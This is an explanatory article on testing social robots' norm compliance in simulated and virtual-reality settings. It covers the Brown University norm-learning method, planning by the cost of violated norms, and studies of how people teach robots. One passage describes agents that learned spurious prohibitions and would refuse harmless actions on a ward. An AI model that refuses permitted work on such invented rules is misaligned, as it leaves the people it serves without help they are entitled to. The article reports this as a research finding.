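# Testing Social Robots' Norm Compliance in Virtual Reality Before Physical Deployment

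## What is a social norm for a robot, and what is a virtual reality test?

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people in places such as hospitals, shops, streets and homes. People there follow social norms, many of them unwritten, and will expect a robot to follow them too, so its builders need a way to find out whether it does. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University, 2020) proposes letting a simulated robot make its mistakes in a virtual world, and deploying the physical robot only once it has proved reliable in obeying norms and trustworthy to users.

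Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medication to a patient, Ms Jones, and finds the door to her room open. It could roll in, knock, speak from the doorway, or wait for a nurse. All four may get the medication delivered, and a program that counted only deliveries would choose the quickest.

Some hospitals already have robots in roughly this position. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* follows one called Moxi at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, where it drops off toiletries and picks up lab samples at a patient's room. Moxi also retrieves medication, and 25 American hospitals have it. Most of this work is fetching and carrying, which is probably appropriate for now. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues watched nurses at work in a New England medical center for 53 hours and concluded, in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying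 Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, that robots at present best suit auxiliary and background roles. Even a robot in such a role needs a way to behave when it reaches Ms Jones's door.

### The parts of a norm

The Brown group defines a norm as an instruction to do something, or not to do it, in a particular context. The instruction is a norm of a community if enough members demand of each other that they follow it, and enough of them do follow it. As a formula:

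N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator, which marks the action as demanded or forbidden, and f is its force. P is prevalence, or how much the community obeys the norm.

The community can be hard to identify. At Ms Jones's door it could be at least the staff or the patients, and they may disagree about a robot that talks. Even the staff of one hospital may not be a single community. *A robot as a co-worker?*, by Boinot, summarises a 2008 study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a hospital's delivery robot, which fitted in well on the post-natal unit and less well in oncology. Workload explains much of the difference, since the post-natal staff had fewer emergencies and always had someone on hand to load the linen, but the result is still a reason to be wary of writing one list of norms for a whole building.

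A context can include narrower contexts with different norms. "Be quiet" is a sensible norm for a patient's room, but "announce yourself" is sensible there when delivering medication. Malle and colleagues treat these as norms for two variants of one context, the second narrower than the first. There would be further variants for a patient who is alone, with a doctor, or with a visitor. They also measured how closely norms are tied to contexts by showing 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a restaurant, and asking them to type what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most widely shared answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of these, 70 of the 80 prescriptions (norms about what to do) and 37 of the 80 prohibitions (norms about what not to do) appeared for one scene only. The participants were not judging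 a hospital robot, but the result suggests that a robot that applies the norms of a corridor in a patient's room will often behave inappropriately.

The action a norm requires can be harder to specify than it looks. *5 years after the Kahn's etiquette-based medicine* (Castelnuovo, 2013) reprints Kahn's well-known checklist for clinicians, which begins, "Ask permission to enter the room; wait for an answer." These are two actions in a fixed order, so a robot that announces itself while already rolling through the doorway breaks the norm. If the robot has no arm to knock with, someone has to choose a substitute and find out whether patients accept it.

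The Brown formula also includes deontic force, which is how strongly a norm prescribes or prohibits an action. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, traditionally sorts actions into obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The Brown formula can instead use a continuous scale, from -1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for what is merely permitted to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. This helps when norms conflict. Malle and colleagues suggest treating "be efficient" as a mild norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3. Suppose "announce yourself before entering" has a force of 0.8 on the ward (an invented figure). Rolling straight in would violate the stronger norm, while stopping to speak would violate only the weaker one, so the robot should stop. With three categories, both norms would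 be obligations, and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

Representing a norm with a single number may imply more precision than anyone has. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a study of the humanoid robot Pepper, uses an interval for each norm instead. In each new context, Pepper asks its human partner which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and each answer updates the interval for that norm.

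It is unclear whether doctors knock often enough for knocking to count as a norm in the hospital case. For *Observation tool to measure patient-centered behaviors on rounds* (Sharp, Williams and colleagues, 2022), an observer joined teams of doctors on ward rounds at a Baltimore hospital. One team, which followed a curriculum in patient-centered care, knocked on entering 78.6% of the time, while the other teams knocked 38.4% of the time. The doctors knew about the observer but not what was on the observer's checklist. Kahn's checklist makes the demand for knocking clear, but the definition also requires that a sufficient number of people comply, and it does not specify that number. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) had already pointed out that when norms change, demand sometimes stays strong while compliance declines. A robot that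 learned by copying the ordinary teams would enter without knocking about three times in five, and Ms Jones would probably not accept the doctors' behavior as an excuse.

The formula describes what people demand of each other. The Brown group applies it to robots by assuming that people will also expect robots in these roles to follow the relevant norms. That seems likely, but researchers should measure whether people will demand the same actions of robots with the same force. Patients might mind a silent robot either more or less than a silent doctor.

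### What is not a norm

Queuing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and insist that others do it. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference that lacks deontic force, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else. Similarly, if Ms Jones likes her water on the left side of her hospital bed, a good robot would remember that, but it would be following her preference rather than a norm of the ward.

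Values such as loyalty and honesty are ideals that a person can live up to through many different actions in many contexts, whereas a norm picks out a particular action in a particular context. Ribino and Lodato, who build norm reasoning into robots at Italy's National Research Council, describe norms as the behavioural expression of abstract values such as politeness. On this view, knocking is one way to express respect for privacy in a hospital. An observer can record whether the robot spoke before it entered the room, but can't directly record whether it was respectful. A test of values therefore has to check whether the robot follows the related norms, or ask people how they judge its behaviour.

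### Complying with a norm and being aware of it

Norm compliance means acting as the norms of the present context require. Norm awareness means recognising which norms apply in that context, and how strongly. (The 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues uses "compliance" more strictly: the agent must know the norm and act because of it. The looser sense is more convenient for testing, since a tester can see what a robot did and can only infer why.)

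A robot can comply with a norm without being aware of it. One that plays a chime and says "delivery" at every door complies at Ms Jones's door at noon, but wakes her up at three in the morning. A robot whose battery dies in the corridor also complies, in that it has intruded on nobody. A well-made test has to rule out such cases. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so by making the shortest route to the goal break the norm in every test episode. A planner with no information about norms reached all its goals but scored zero for reaching them without a violation.

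The opposite failure, awareness without compliance, also occurs. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes, with a first-person view. In one kind of task, a friend asks for help finding a ball that is in somebody else's bedroom. The instructions did not mention the norm. Across all the tasks, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of runs and followed the norm in 24.7%. Compliance with the norm of staying out of private rooms was 0.7%. When the researchers stated the rule explicitly in the instructions, compliance with it rose to 71.3%. So most of the problem had been a lack of awareness, but the models still broke the rule in more than a quarter of runs when it was in their instructions.

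The models had less trouble knowing general rules than recognizing which rule applied. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro general norms from a large database, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts of the scene, without mentioning any rule, raised it to 67.1%. A contributor to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) had raised a similar concern about robots, observing that a person screaming alone at home is quite different from a person screaming at a sporting event, and that a robot needs the context to tell them apart.

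*NormGym* separates the two abilities more sharply, because its norms are arbitrary and no model could have met them in training. A newcomer has 200 steps to work out a hidden rule by watching a small community and seeing whom it penalises. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed its task without a violation in 44.0% of episodes, compared with 90.7% when it was told the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% without being told. The setting is a flat grid with simple moves, so the 90.7% does not predict how a robot would behave in a ward. But a tester who saw only the 44.0% would not know whether to work on the robot's understanding of norms or on its ability to carry them out.

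### The vocabulary of simulation

A game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, is software that draws a three-dimensional world and runs the events in it. It includes a physics engine, which computes how simulated bodies move, collide and exert forces. The Brown paper calls Unity 3D both a game engine and a physics engine, but "game engine" is the accurate term. Engineers can also use simulators made for robotics. Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim to develop Moxi 2.0, which it began rolling out in August 2026. The company advertises quicker responses to crowded hallways and opening elevator doors, which concern safe movement. Engineers can also use a simulator to test social behavior, such as whether the robot speaks at a patient's door.

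Virtual reality (VR) is a simulated 3D world that a person sees through a headset, which tracks the wearer's head and adjusts the view to match. The same world shown on an ordinary monitor is screen-based. Presence is the participant's feeling of being in the virtual place or with the virtual robot. A simulated person is a human figure that a program moves. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself, so that researchers can learn how people would respond to abilities the robot does not yet have.

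### Three arrangements, three questions

People speak of testing a robot "in simulation" for at least three different arrangements, and the results are not interchangeable.

One kind of test puts a simulated robot among simulated people, with no human taking part. *NormAct* and *NormGym* both work this way. Strictly, this is not virtual reality, since nobody wears a headset. The test can check whether the robot's program picks the action that a given list of norms requires, across many variations: door open or shut, patient asleep or awake, doctor present or not. But the list must already be right, because a robot that follows a programmer's mistaken idea of what patients want will still pass. The simulated people's reactions are also far easier to interpret than those of real people. In *NormGym*, a red X immediately and publicly marks every offender. A real patient may say nothing to the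 robot and complain to a nurse an hour later, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real settings may be noisy.

Having people watch the robot on a screen fills part of that gap. The viewer sees the robot enter Ms Jones's room and judges whether it should have done so and, if not, how bad the lapse was. If the viewers come from the right community, their judgments are evidence of which actions people demand and how strongly. Viewers can also teach the robot. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. But viewers cannot easily report how it feels to be the person in bed, because they are watching the robot enter someone else's room.

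To study how people act and feel when a robot's behaviour is directed at them, the participant has to be in the room or feel as if they were. With a headset on, they can lie in the virtual bed while the robot comes through the virtual door, and the researcher can see whether they answer it, turn towards it or draw back. The test is informative only to the extent that the participant feels present. A headset alone is not enough, because the wearer may only be watching. The Brown group planned to start participants as observers of the virtual scene, free to move their heads and notice subtle shifts of context. Observers like these have a better view than someone at a monitor, but the robot is still interacting with somebody else.

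Who controls the robot matters as much as where the participant sits. If a program controls it, a headset session tests both the robot's choices and the participant's reactions. If a hidden operator controls it, the participant may come to trust a robot that always spoke at the right moment, but the researcher won't learn whether the robot's own program would have spoken at all.

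## Why test norms in simulation before using a physical robot?

A hospital could skip the simulator and put the physical robot on the ward, with a nurse beside it for a month to correct each mistake as it happened. New staff learn much of their job this way. The case for a simulator therefore depends on what it offers that the nurse can't, and some arguments for such an advantage are stronger than others.

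### Learning what not to do

A robot can observe people following prescriptions, but prohibitions are harder to learn by watching because people who accept them avoid the prohibited behaviour. A robot that follows nurses around will see them knock and introduce themselves, but it will rarely see anyone discuss a patient's diagnosis in a crowded lift. Malle and colleagues see this as an important reason to let the robot make its mistakes in a virtual space, where human teachers can correct it. Asking people to list prohibitions only partly solves the problem. In the Brown group's study of everyday scenes, participants typed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and agreed less about them.

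Many programs that learn norms by observation rely on signs that somebody has broken one, such as a punishment. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, considered learning this way difficult, if not impossible, where nearly everyone complies. Their program instead observes an agent, infers its goal, and generates the other plans that would have reached that goal. Any step that occurs in those plans but never in anyone's behaviour becomes a candidate prohibition. For example, if the shortest route to the pharmacy runs through the relatives' room and no nurse ever takes it, the robot can mark the room as possibly off limits. The method requires information about all the routes that nurses could have taken, and its basic version assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm.

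So agents can learn about prohibitions by watching others comply. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, even found a case where prohibitions were easier to learn than prescriptions. Their simulated agents pick apples and keep a river clean, and newcomers learn the rules by watching. As new agents replaced those that died, a ban on over-picking persisted even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river tended to disappear, because only agents in a particular role performed them.

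The newcomers learned too many rules. In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, of which the others followed five. It found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the extras were near-duplicates of real rules. Others were what the researchers call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the agents cleaned the river so regularly that nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden then. A ward robot with this fault would refuse to do harmless things, and its builders might take a long time to notice because it would seldom offend anyone.

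An example with invented numbers shows why seeing nurses avoid an action is weak evidence that a rule forbids it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the ward forbids waiting inside the curtain around a bed, and that without a rule a nurse would wait there on 5% of visits. It then watches 20 visits in which no nurse does so. The chance of seeing this is 1 if the rule exists and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in the prohibition should rise from 50% to only 74%. Suppose instead that a simulated robot waits inside the curtain once, in front of a teacher who would object 90% of the time if there were a rule and 5% of the time if there were not. An objection would raise the robot's confidence from 50% to 95%, while acceptance would lower it to about 10%.

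People seem to learn from objections in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) gave 200 Americans illustrated stories in which one person leaves a tray on a restaurant table and another drops litter in the street. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again if an onlooker asked the offender to correct the violation.

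On a real ward, the robot would see few norm violations and even fewer objections to them. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes an experiment in which actors threw litter onto the platform at two railway stations in Cologne, each time in front of a passenger standing alone. Only 59 of 404 passengers objected. A robot that broke a norm there and heard no objection would learn almost nothing, whereas a teacher in a simulator has agreed to judge every action. The shortage of objections seems a stronger reason to use simulation than the shortage of violations, because a physical robot could at least break norms itself.

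But the safety that makes teachers frank also makes them unlike bystanders. Passengers in Cologne considered a large bag of litter worse than a coffee cup, and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, yet they objected to the two about equally often. Among people who said that the litter bothered them but that they would stay silent, 60% said they feared retaliation. In earlier laboratory experiments, where punishing a worse offence cost no more, people punished worse offences more. A teacher's corrections are therefore good evidence of what people think a robot should do, but not of whether Ms Jones would tell it off. Consequences may also make people more likely to object. A patient whose painkillers are late because the robot is blocking the door has a reason to complain that a participant in a headset lacks.

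Norms can be tested in simulation without a headset or even pictures. The Brown group's first teaching exercise, for example, uses text. A 3D scene becomes useful for norms about distance, timing and manner, because a teacher can hardly judge these from the words "the robot enters the room".

### Keeping people out of harm's way

A physical robot that gets a norm wrong can run over a foot or trap someone in a corridor. In *Virtual Reality for Safe Testing and Development in Collaborative Robotics*, Bermúdez i Badia, Silva and colleagues (2022) point out that VR lets an experimenter put a person within reach of a moving robot arm and record their movements and stress without the risk of the arm hitting them. They write mainly about robots that share work with people, often in factories. The safety concern also applies to hospital delivery robots, which are gentler than industrial arms but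 move among patients, who are easier to knock over than factory workers.

Researchers do have physical robots break norms on purpose, though they choose the norms carefully. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a physical NAO, a small humanoid controlled by a hidden operator. In two of the rounds it lost, the robot cheated by changing its hand, swore, or insulted the player. For a control group, it stretched its hand instead. All three violations drew more visible emotion than the stretch, and swearing and insults amused more players than cheating did. Cheating made players talk more. On average, they spoke 35% of their words in the two rounds when the robot cheated, compared with 6.5% in the two rounds when it stretched. A test that only counted violations would not show these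 differences.

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a University of Waterloo thesis by Lawrence, also used a physical robot, the larger Fetch, which has wheels and an arm. The robot competed against participants in a scavenger hunt. For half of the 60 people in the analysis, it behaved well. For the rest, it rammed boxes marked "Fragile", ran over into the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where everyone had to be quiet, and stole a cup. Those participants trusted it less (12.6 against 14.7, on a scale from 5 to 25) and felt more discomfort (14.8 against 11.6, on a scale from 6 to 30). The journal version, *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), also reports lower perceived competence, although that difference was not statistically significant in the thesis.

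Some of the lost trust may instead have been annoyance at losing. The violations often won the robot the game, and participants believed that each object they found was worth two dollars to them.

Neither robot touched a participant or drove at one. Lawrence's participants had to stay on a marked spot until the robot had returned to its own. This sensible precaution ruled out testing norms about distance and contact, which a robot in a patient's room could break. Researchers can test these norms in VR. *Exploring Behavioral Anthropomorphism with Robots in Virtual Reality* describes 16 people meeting a series of robots, with virtual and physical elements, that approached and bumped into them. *XR³* (2026) presents a platform for studying touch that a robot initiates. A hidden operator performs the same actions in each trial while the virtual robot displays more or less of the operator's expression.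 The platform is meant to make the touch feel realistic while keeping the participant safe.

"Safe" here means safe from injury. The participant may still be frightened, and the test partly depends on that, because someone who feels nothing when a virtual robot drives at them probably doesn't feel present enough for their reaction to be informative. Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues suggest using heart rate and skin conductance to detect a fight-or-flight response when a virtual robot hits someone. They also describe an experiment by Etzi and colleagues in which participants reported discomfort when a virtual robot changed speed, but their bodily signals didn't show it. Only ten people took part, so the signals may have been too noisy. Experimenters should warn people about an unpleasant scene and let them stop it, as they would with a physical robot.

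Headsets can also make people ill. *Effectiveness and Adverse Effects of Immersive Technologies Used for Rehabilitation* cites a review of 46 experiments in which an average of 15.6% of participants dropped out because of VR sickness. The rate varies widely between studies. In *Consumption of a diet high in fat and sugar*, which tested navigation in a virtual environment, motion sickness stopped 47 of 120 students (39%) from completing the task. In *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment*, which presented moral dilemmas in VR, it stopped two participants (3%).

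Dropouts from sickness can skew the evidence when a hospital robot is tested in virtual reality, because patients who are already dizzy or nauseous may be the first to take the headset off, and they're among the people the robot will meet. Designers can reduce sickness by slowing down movement in the simulation. *Point of View* (2026), a study of how a person's viewpoint affects how sociable a robot seems, used virtual pedestrians that walked at 0.85 metres per second, at the low end of normal walking speed. That was reasonable for the study's question, but if patients are bothered by a robot that moves fast, a slowed-down test will hide the problem.

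### Replaying a scene

No two deliveries on a ward are alike, so if Ms Jones minds the robot on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, the cause could be its new greeting or a better night's sleep. In a simulator, the tester can keep the room, the lighting and the robot's path the same and change only the greeting. *Point of View* used VR partly for this reason. It acknowledges that a real robot's noise, presence and apparent danger might provoke stronger reactions, but those cues would also have made it harder to tell whether viewpoint caused a reaction.

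Replaying a simulated scene may not reproduce it exactly. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeatedly ran identical scenes of cars and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Under some conditions, positions strayed from their average by as much as 59 centimetres. One possible cause is that a game engine may base the length of its next physics step on how long the last frame took to process. The steps then get longer when the computer is busy, which can change the outcome of a collision. Players don't mind this variation, and game developers care more about speed, but at Ms Jones's door 59 centimetres could be the difference between a robot that waits on the threshold and one that is already inside.

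Chance and colleagues considered a deviation of 1 centimetre acceptable. They stayed within that limit only by keeping the computer at or below 75% of its capacity and ending each run when a vehicle collided with something. A robot tester can take a similar precaution by running the unchanged scene many times and measuring how much the results vary. If they vary as much as the results change when the new greeting is introduced, the tester can't attribute that change to the greeting.

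Participants remember earlier scenes even after the simulation is reset. Someone who has already met a rude robot will be on guard the second time, so researchers still need to use several groups of people or vary the order of scenes between participants.

### Staging rare events

A hospital robot might work for months before a fire alarm sounds during a delivery or a patient collapses in a doorway as it arrives. An emergency is a bad time to discover that the robot can't respond appropriately. Norms also change abruptly in an emergency, when a robot that politely announces itself and waits for an answer gets in the way. Testers can make rare events as frequent as they like in simulation, as Chance and colleagues note about driving.

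Researchers already use VR to study people's trust in robots in situations that would be dangerous in real life. In *Red or Blue Door*, 75 people worked with an autonomous drone in a virtual maze that simulated a military search, and the drone broke their trust either through an error or by choice. *ROBOPOL* (2025) uses VR to refine a robot that communicates with pedestrians crossing the road, before testing it in real traffic. Participants watch clips of crossings with different amounts of traffic and rate how safe they feel from 0 to 100. Clips without the robot provide a baseline.

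This argument is strong for emergencies that testers have anticipated. If no tester has imagined a patient mistaking the robot for a commode, the simulation won't include it, but a nurse walking beside a physical robot might see it happen in the first week.

### Cost, speed and robots that don't exist yet

Kassem and Michahelles (2022), in *Exploring Human-robot Interaction by Simulating Robots*, built three virtual environments in Unity for studies of robots at work. The software was free, while buying and installing a robot would have cost thousands of euros. A bachelor's student who had never used Unity learned within three weeks to connect it to the software that controls the robot. The team could also begin experimenting with a robot made of interchangeable modules before the engineers had finished building any of them. However, the researchers were reporting their own experiences and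 did not build physical versions to compare the total cost.

For norms, being able to test early may matter more than the money simulation saves. At a demonstration of the ROBOPOL robot, people commented on its height, its facial expressions and whether its gestures matched the movement of traffic. A designer can change a virtual robot's height in minutes. Once a hospital has bought 20 physical robots, it will probably try to make their greeting more polite rather than change their height.

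Kassem and Michahelles still prefer a physical robot for some purposes. They expect a robot's physical presence to help people judge whether they feel safe with it and trust it, and they consider a real robot more suitable for certification. Simulation therefore saves the most while the design is still changing.

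## How would a robot be taught and tested on norms in a simulator?

The Brown group's method has four stages. Researchers first find out which norms hold in the community where the robot will work. They then build those norms into a program that can plan with them. Next, people from the community correct the program's plans. Finally, the researchers repeat the building and correcting, adding abilities such as scene recognition. For most of this time the robot is only a program that proposes actions, first in text and later through a simulated robot. Malle and colleagues expect the corrections to continue after deployment.

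### Finding out which norms apply

Probably no hospital manual lists everything expected of someone delivering medication on a ward. The group calls its first attempt at such a list the Starting Norm Base, and it tried two ways of collecting norms from people.

In one study, 80 people typed norms for pictured scenes. Each person saw four of the eight scenes, had up to 60 seconds for each, and listed either only prescriptions or only prohibitions. Two assistants then merged different wordings of the same norm, such as "read" and "read a book". People listed an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms, depending on the scene. On average, 77% of participants typed a scene's most popular prescription, but a fifth or fewer typed the one ranked tenth. Malle and colleagues attribute this drop to the open-ended task, since someone who leaves out a norm may still accept it.

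In these lists, prescriptions were also more specific to a single scene than prohibitions were. A typical prohibition appeared in about one of the other seven scenes, while a typical prescription appeared in almost none. A hospital might therefore be able to reuse many of its prohibitions from room to room but have to collect prescriptions for each room separately. Norms probably differ less between hospital rooms than these figures suggest, because the scenes included a beach, a cave and a boardroom, which have less in common than a corridor and a patient's room.

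In the other study, the group showed 100 people a scene and a series of 14 actions, and asked them to press a key to indicate whether each action was prescribed (or, for some participants, prohibited) in that scene. Seven of the actions came from the scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. People recognised more than 90% of the scene's own prescriptions, in a little over a second, but they also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. They were slower with prohibitions and distinguished the scene's own less clearly from the others. Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because people will think of them immediately and expect the robot to follow them.

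People forget some norms when they have to type them from memory, and they agree to norms that belong in other settings when they only have to say yes. A hospital could ask some of its staff to list norms and others to judge the list, then keep only the norms that far more than half of the second group accept.

The participants were online workers judging what people should do, so the results are evidence about the methods, not about hospital wards. For a nurse-assistant robot, Malle and colleagues would also consult training materials and hospital manuals, and interview the people concerned. They also have a way to measure deontic force, or how strong a norm is, using ordinary words. In several of their studies, people largely agreed on how to order these words by strength, with "frowned upon" near the weak end of the prohibitions and "forbidden" at the strong end. A nurse can probably say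 whether an action is suggested or required, even without knowing whether the norm's force is 0.4 or 0.8.

### The norm base

The norm base works like a large table, with a row for each context, a column for each action the robot can perform, and a deontic force in each cell that somebody has filled in. (The group draws it as a cube, with force as the third dimension.) Each filled cell is one norm:

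N = C ↦ D_f(A)

A norm specifies the deontic force D_f of an action A in a context C. When the robot enters a patient's room, it looks up the norms for that context and uses them to plan.

Most cells stay empty, and the robot treats those actions as irrelevant in that context. Malle and colleagues modelled this on their participants, who thought of only a handful of actions for each scene. This keeps planning manageable because the robot doesn't have to consider thousands of rules each time it enters a room. However, a cell can be empty either because nobody minds the action or because nobody thought of it. If no member of staff mentioned reading a medicine's label aloud while a visitor is in the room, the robot has no rule against doing so.

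### Planning by the cost of violations

The group starts from a standard planning tool, the Markov decision process, which describes the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward for getting there. The robot then looks for the course of action with the highest total reward. Because the reward depends only on where an action leads, a polite delivery and a blunt one are worth the same if Ms Jones ends up with her medication.

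An engineer could fix this by rewarding the robot for making patients happy, but the robot would then need to estimate how happy they are. The Brown group instead gives the action itself a value. The robot speaks politely to follow the norm, even if it can't tell how that affects Ms Jones.

Counting "be efficient" as a norm lets the robot compare politeness with speed, since both then have a deontic force. The robot receives a penalty for violating a norm but no reward for following one, because otherwise it could accumulate unlimited reward just by not crashing into objects.

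The robot looks for a plan that reaches the goal at the lowest cost in violated norms. Malle and colleagues give no exact formula for the total, but the simplest is to add up the forces, ignoring the minus signs of prohibitions:

cost of a plan = sum of |D_f| over the norms it violates

Suppose three norms apply when the robot brings medication to Ms Jones's room: "announce yourself" (0.8), "be quiet" (0.6) and "be efficient" (0.3). The 0.3 is the group's example, and the other two values are invented.

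| Plan | Norms violated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enter silently | Announce yourself | 0.8 |
| Stop and announce loudly | Be quiet, be efficient | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Stop and announce softly | Be efficient | 0.3 |

The robot stops and speaks softly, as a considerate nurse would. If its speaker had only one volume, it would have to choose between the other two rows, and it would enter silently even though "announce yourself" is the strongest norm. If "be quiet" had a force of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the penalty for a loud announcement would fall to 0.7 and the robot would make it. So a modest error in a single force can change what the robot does.

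The same arithmetic handles some exceptions. If the ward's staff give "announce yourself" a force of only 0.2 when the patient is asleep, entering silently carries a penalty of only 0.2 and becomes the best plan. Nobody has to write a special rule for the night, but the robot must detect that Ms Jones is asleep.

Adding up forces also lets enough small discourtesies outweigh one serious wrong. Three norms of 0.3 come to 0.9, more than the 0.8 for announcing yourself. A hospital would not want some norms, such as not giving a patient somebody else's medication, traded for any number of mild ones. Malle and colleagues suggest a threshold, perhaps 0.5, at which the robot must ask a supervisor before it trades one norm against another. As they word it, the robot asks about norms below the threshold. A hospital would presumably want it to ask about norms above the threshold instead, because otherwise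 the robot would call a nurse whenever being polite would delay it by a few seconds.

### The Norm-Learning Game

The Starting Norm Base is bound to contain mistakes. To find them, the group designed the Norm-Learning Game, in which a robot proposes plans and human teachers from the community correct them.

A round begins with the teacher telling the robot where it is and what to do. For example, the robot might be at the front desk, where a supervising nurse asks it to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot looks up the norms for each context it will pass through and proposes a sequence of actions. The teacher objects to whatever seems wrong, and the robot changes its norm base accordingly. Many rounds with many teachers produce a Refined Norm Base.

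Malle and colleagues expect at least three kinds of mistake. The robot may misidentify the context, for example by failing to distinguish a patient who is alone from one who is with a doctor. The teacher then names the right context and can point out the cues that identify it. The robot may also lack a norm, such as the need to get the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication, and the teacher then adds that norm to the context. Or the robot may know the right norms but give one of them the wrong force, so that it enters through an open door when it should have announced itself first. The teacher then says which action matters more, and the robot adjusts the forces while keeping both actions in its list.

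When a teacher corrects the force of a norm, the robot usually learns less than it needs. Suppose the teacher says that entering silently is bad but announcing loudly is worse. If a, q and e are the forces of "announce yourself", "be quiet" and "be efficient", the robot has learned only that a < q + e. The values in the table satisfy this inequality, but so do countless others. Narrowing them down takes many comparisons, or a teacher who uses graded words like "required".

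Diagnosing a mistake may be harder than correcting it. A robot that enters Ms Jones's room without announcing itself might have mistaken the room for the corridor, might never have learned the norm, or might treat it as unimportant. The teacher sees the same behaviour in all three cases. If the robot has mistaken the room for the corridor and the teacher tells it that announcing itself is very important here, it may store this under "corridor" and start announcing itself to everyone it passes.

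The restrictions in the first version of the game avoid much of this confusion. The teacher supplies the starting context, so the robot does not have to recognise it. The robot has a fixed list of actions, and teachers pick from it when they add a norm. Teachers also choose from set types of feedback, such as adding a norm or changing a force, instead of saying whatever they like.

The robot can also compare all its teachers' answers afterwards, point out contradictions, and ask for clarification. This seems particularly useful in a hospital, where day and night staff may disagree about noise without realizing it. The night staff may be right about the night, however, and the robot would then need to treat day and night as separate contexts instead of seeking a compromise.

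### From text to a virtual ward

A text description includes only what its writer thought worth mentioning. For the next version of the game, the group planned to build hospital corridors and patients' rooms in Unity and to control the simulated robot through ROS Reality, software that links virtual reality to the programs engineers use to run robots. The new version would reuse the text game's norm base and list of actions. Teachers would first observe the robot and later correct it in their own words.

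The robot would also no longer need to be told where it is. It could infer the context from the virtual scene, starting with broad categories such as "hallway" or "patient room". This makes the test harder and more informative, because a robot that has learned every norm for a patient room still fails if it doesn't recognise that it has entered one.

Malle and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by saying that a full test of the model was yet to come. They had tested the methods for identifying norms, but the planner and the game were still proposals.

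### What the group has built since

The group later studied how people teach. In Chi and Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, teachers could instruct the simulated robot (tell it the right action) or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. They changed methods depending on the task's difficulty, the robot's latest action and how well it had been learning. Chi and Malle (2023) add in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that teachers respond to their growing trust in the robot.

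*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) similarly reports that when people had to choose between instructing and evaluating the robot, they more often instructed it after an error and evaluated it after a success. A game that only lets people score the robot would therefore prevent them from giving instructions after a mistake, when they are more likely to want to.

None of this shows that a robot would learn from such teaching. In Chi and Malle's (2024) *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, the experimenters controlled the virtual robot's progress from frequent mistakes to near-perfect behaviour over a 15-trial training session, so it would have improved whatever its teachers said. That was a reasonable choice because the study was about the teachers' trust.

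Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, studied the other half of the problem, with a robot that really learned and teachers that were programs. The robot moved around a grid of 5 by 10 squares in five colours. One colour marked the goal, and others stood for prohibited rooms. An instruction made the robot more likely to take the action the teacher had named. An evaluation was a number f, and the robot adjusted itself to reduce

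−f × log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is its probability of taking action a in situation s. A positive score therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

Combining instruction and evaluation worked. More instruction tended to mean fewer violations, while more evaluation tended to mean that the robot reached the goal more often. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation. The exact proportions made only a modest difference, which is useful because a hospital can't tell its nurses how often to give each kind of feedback.

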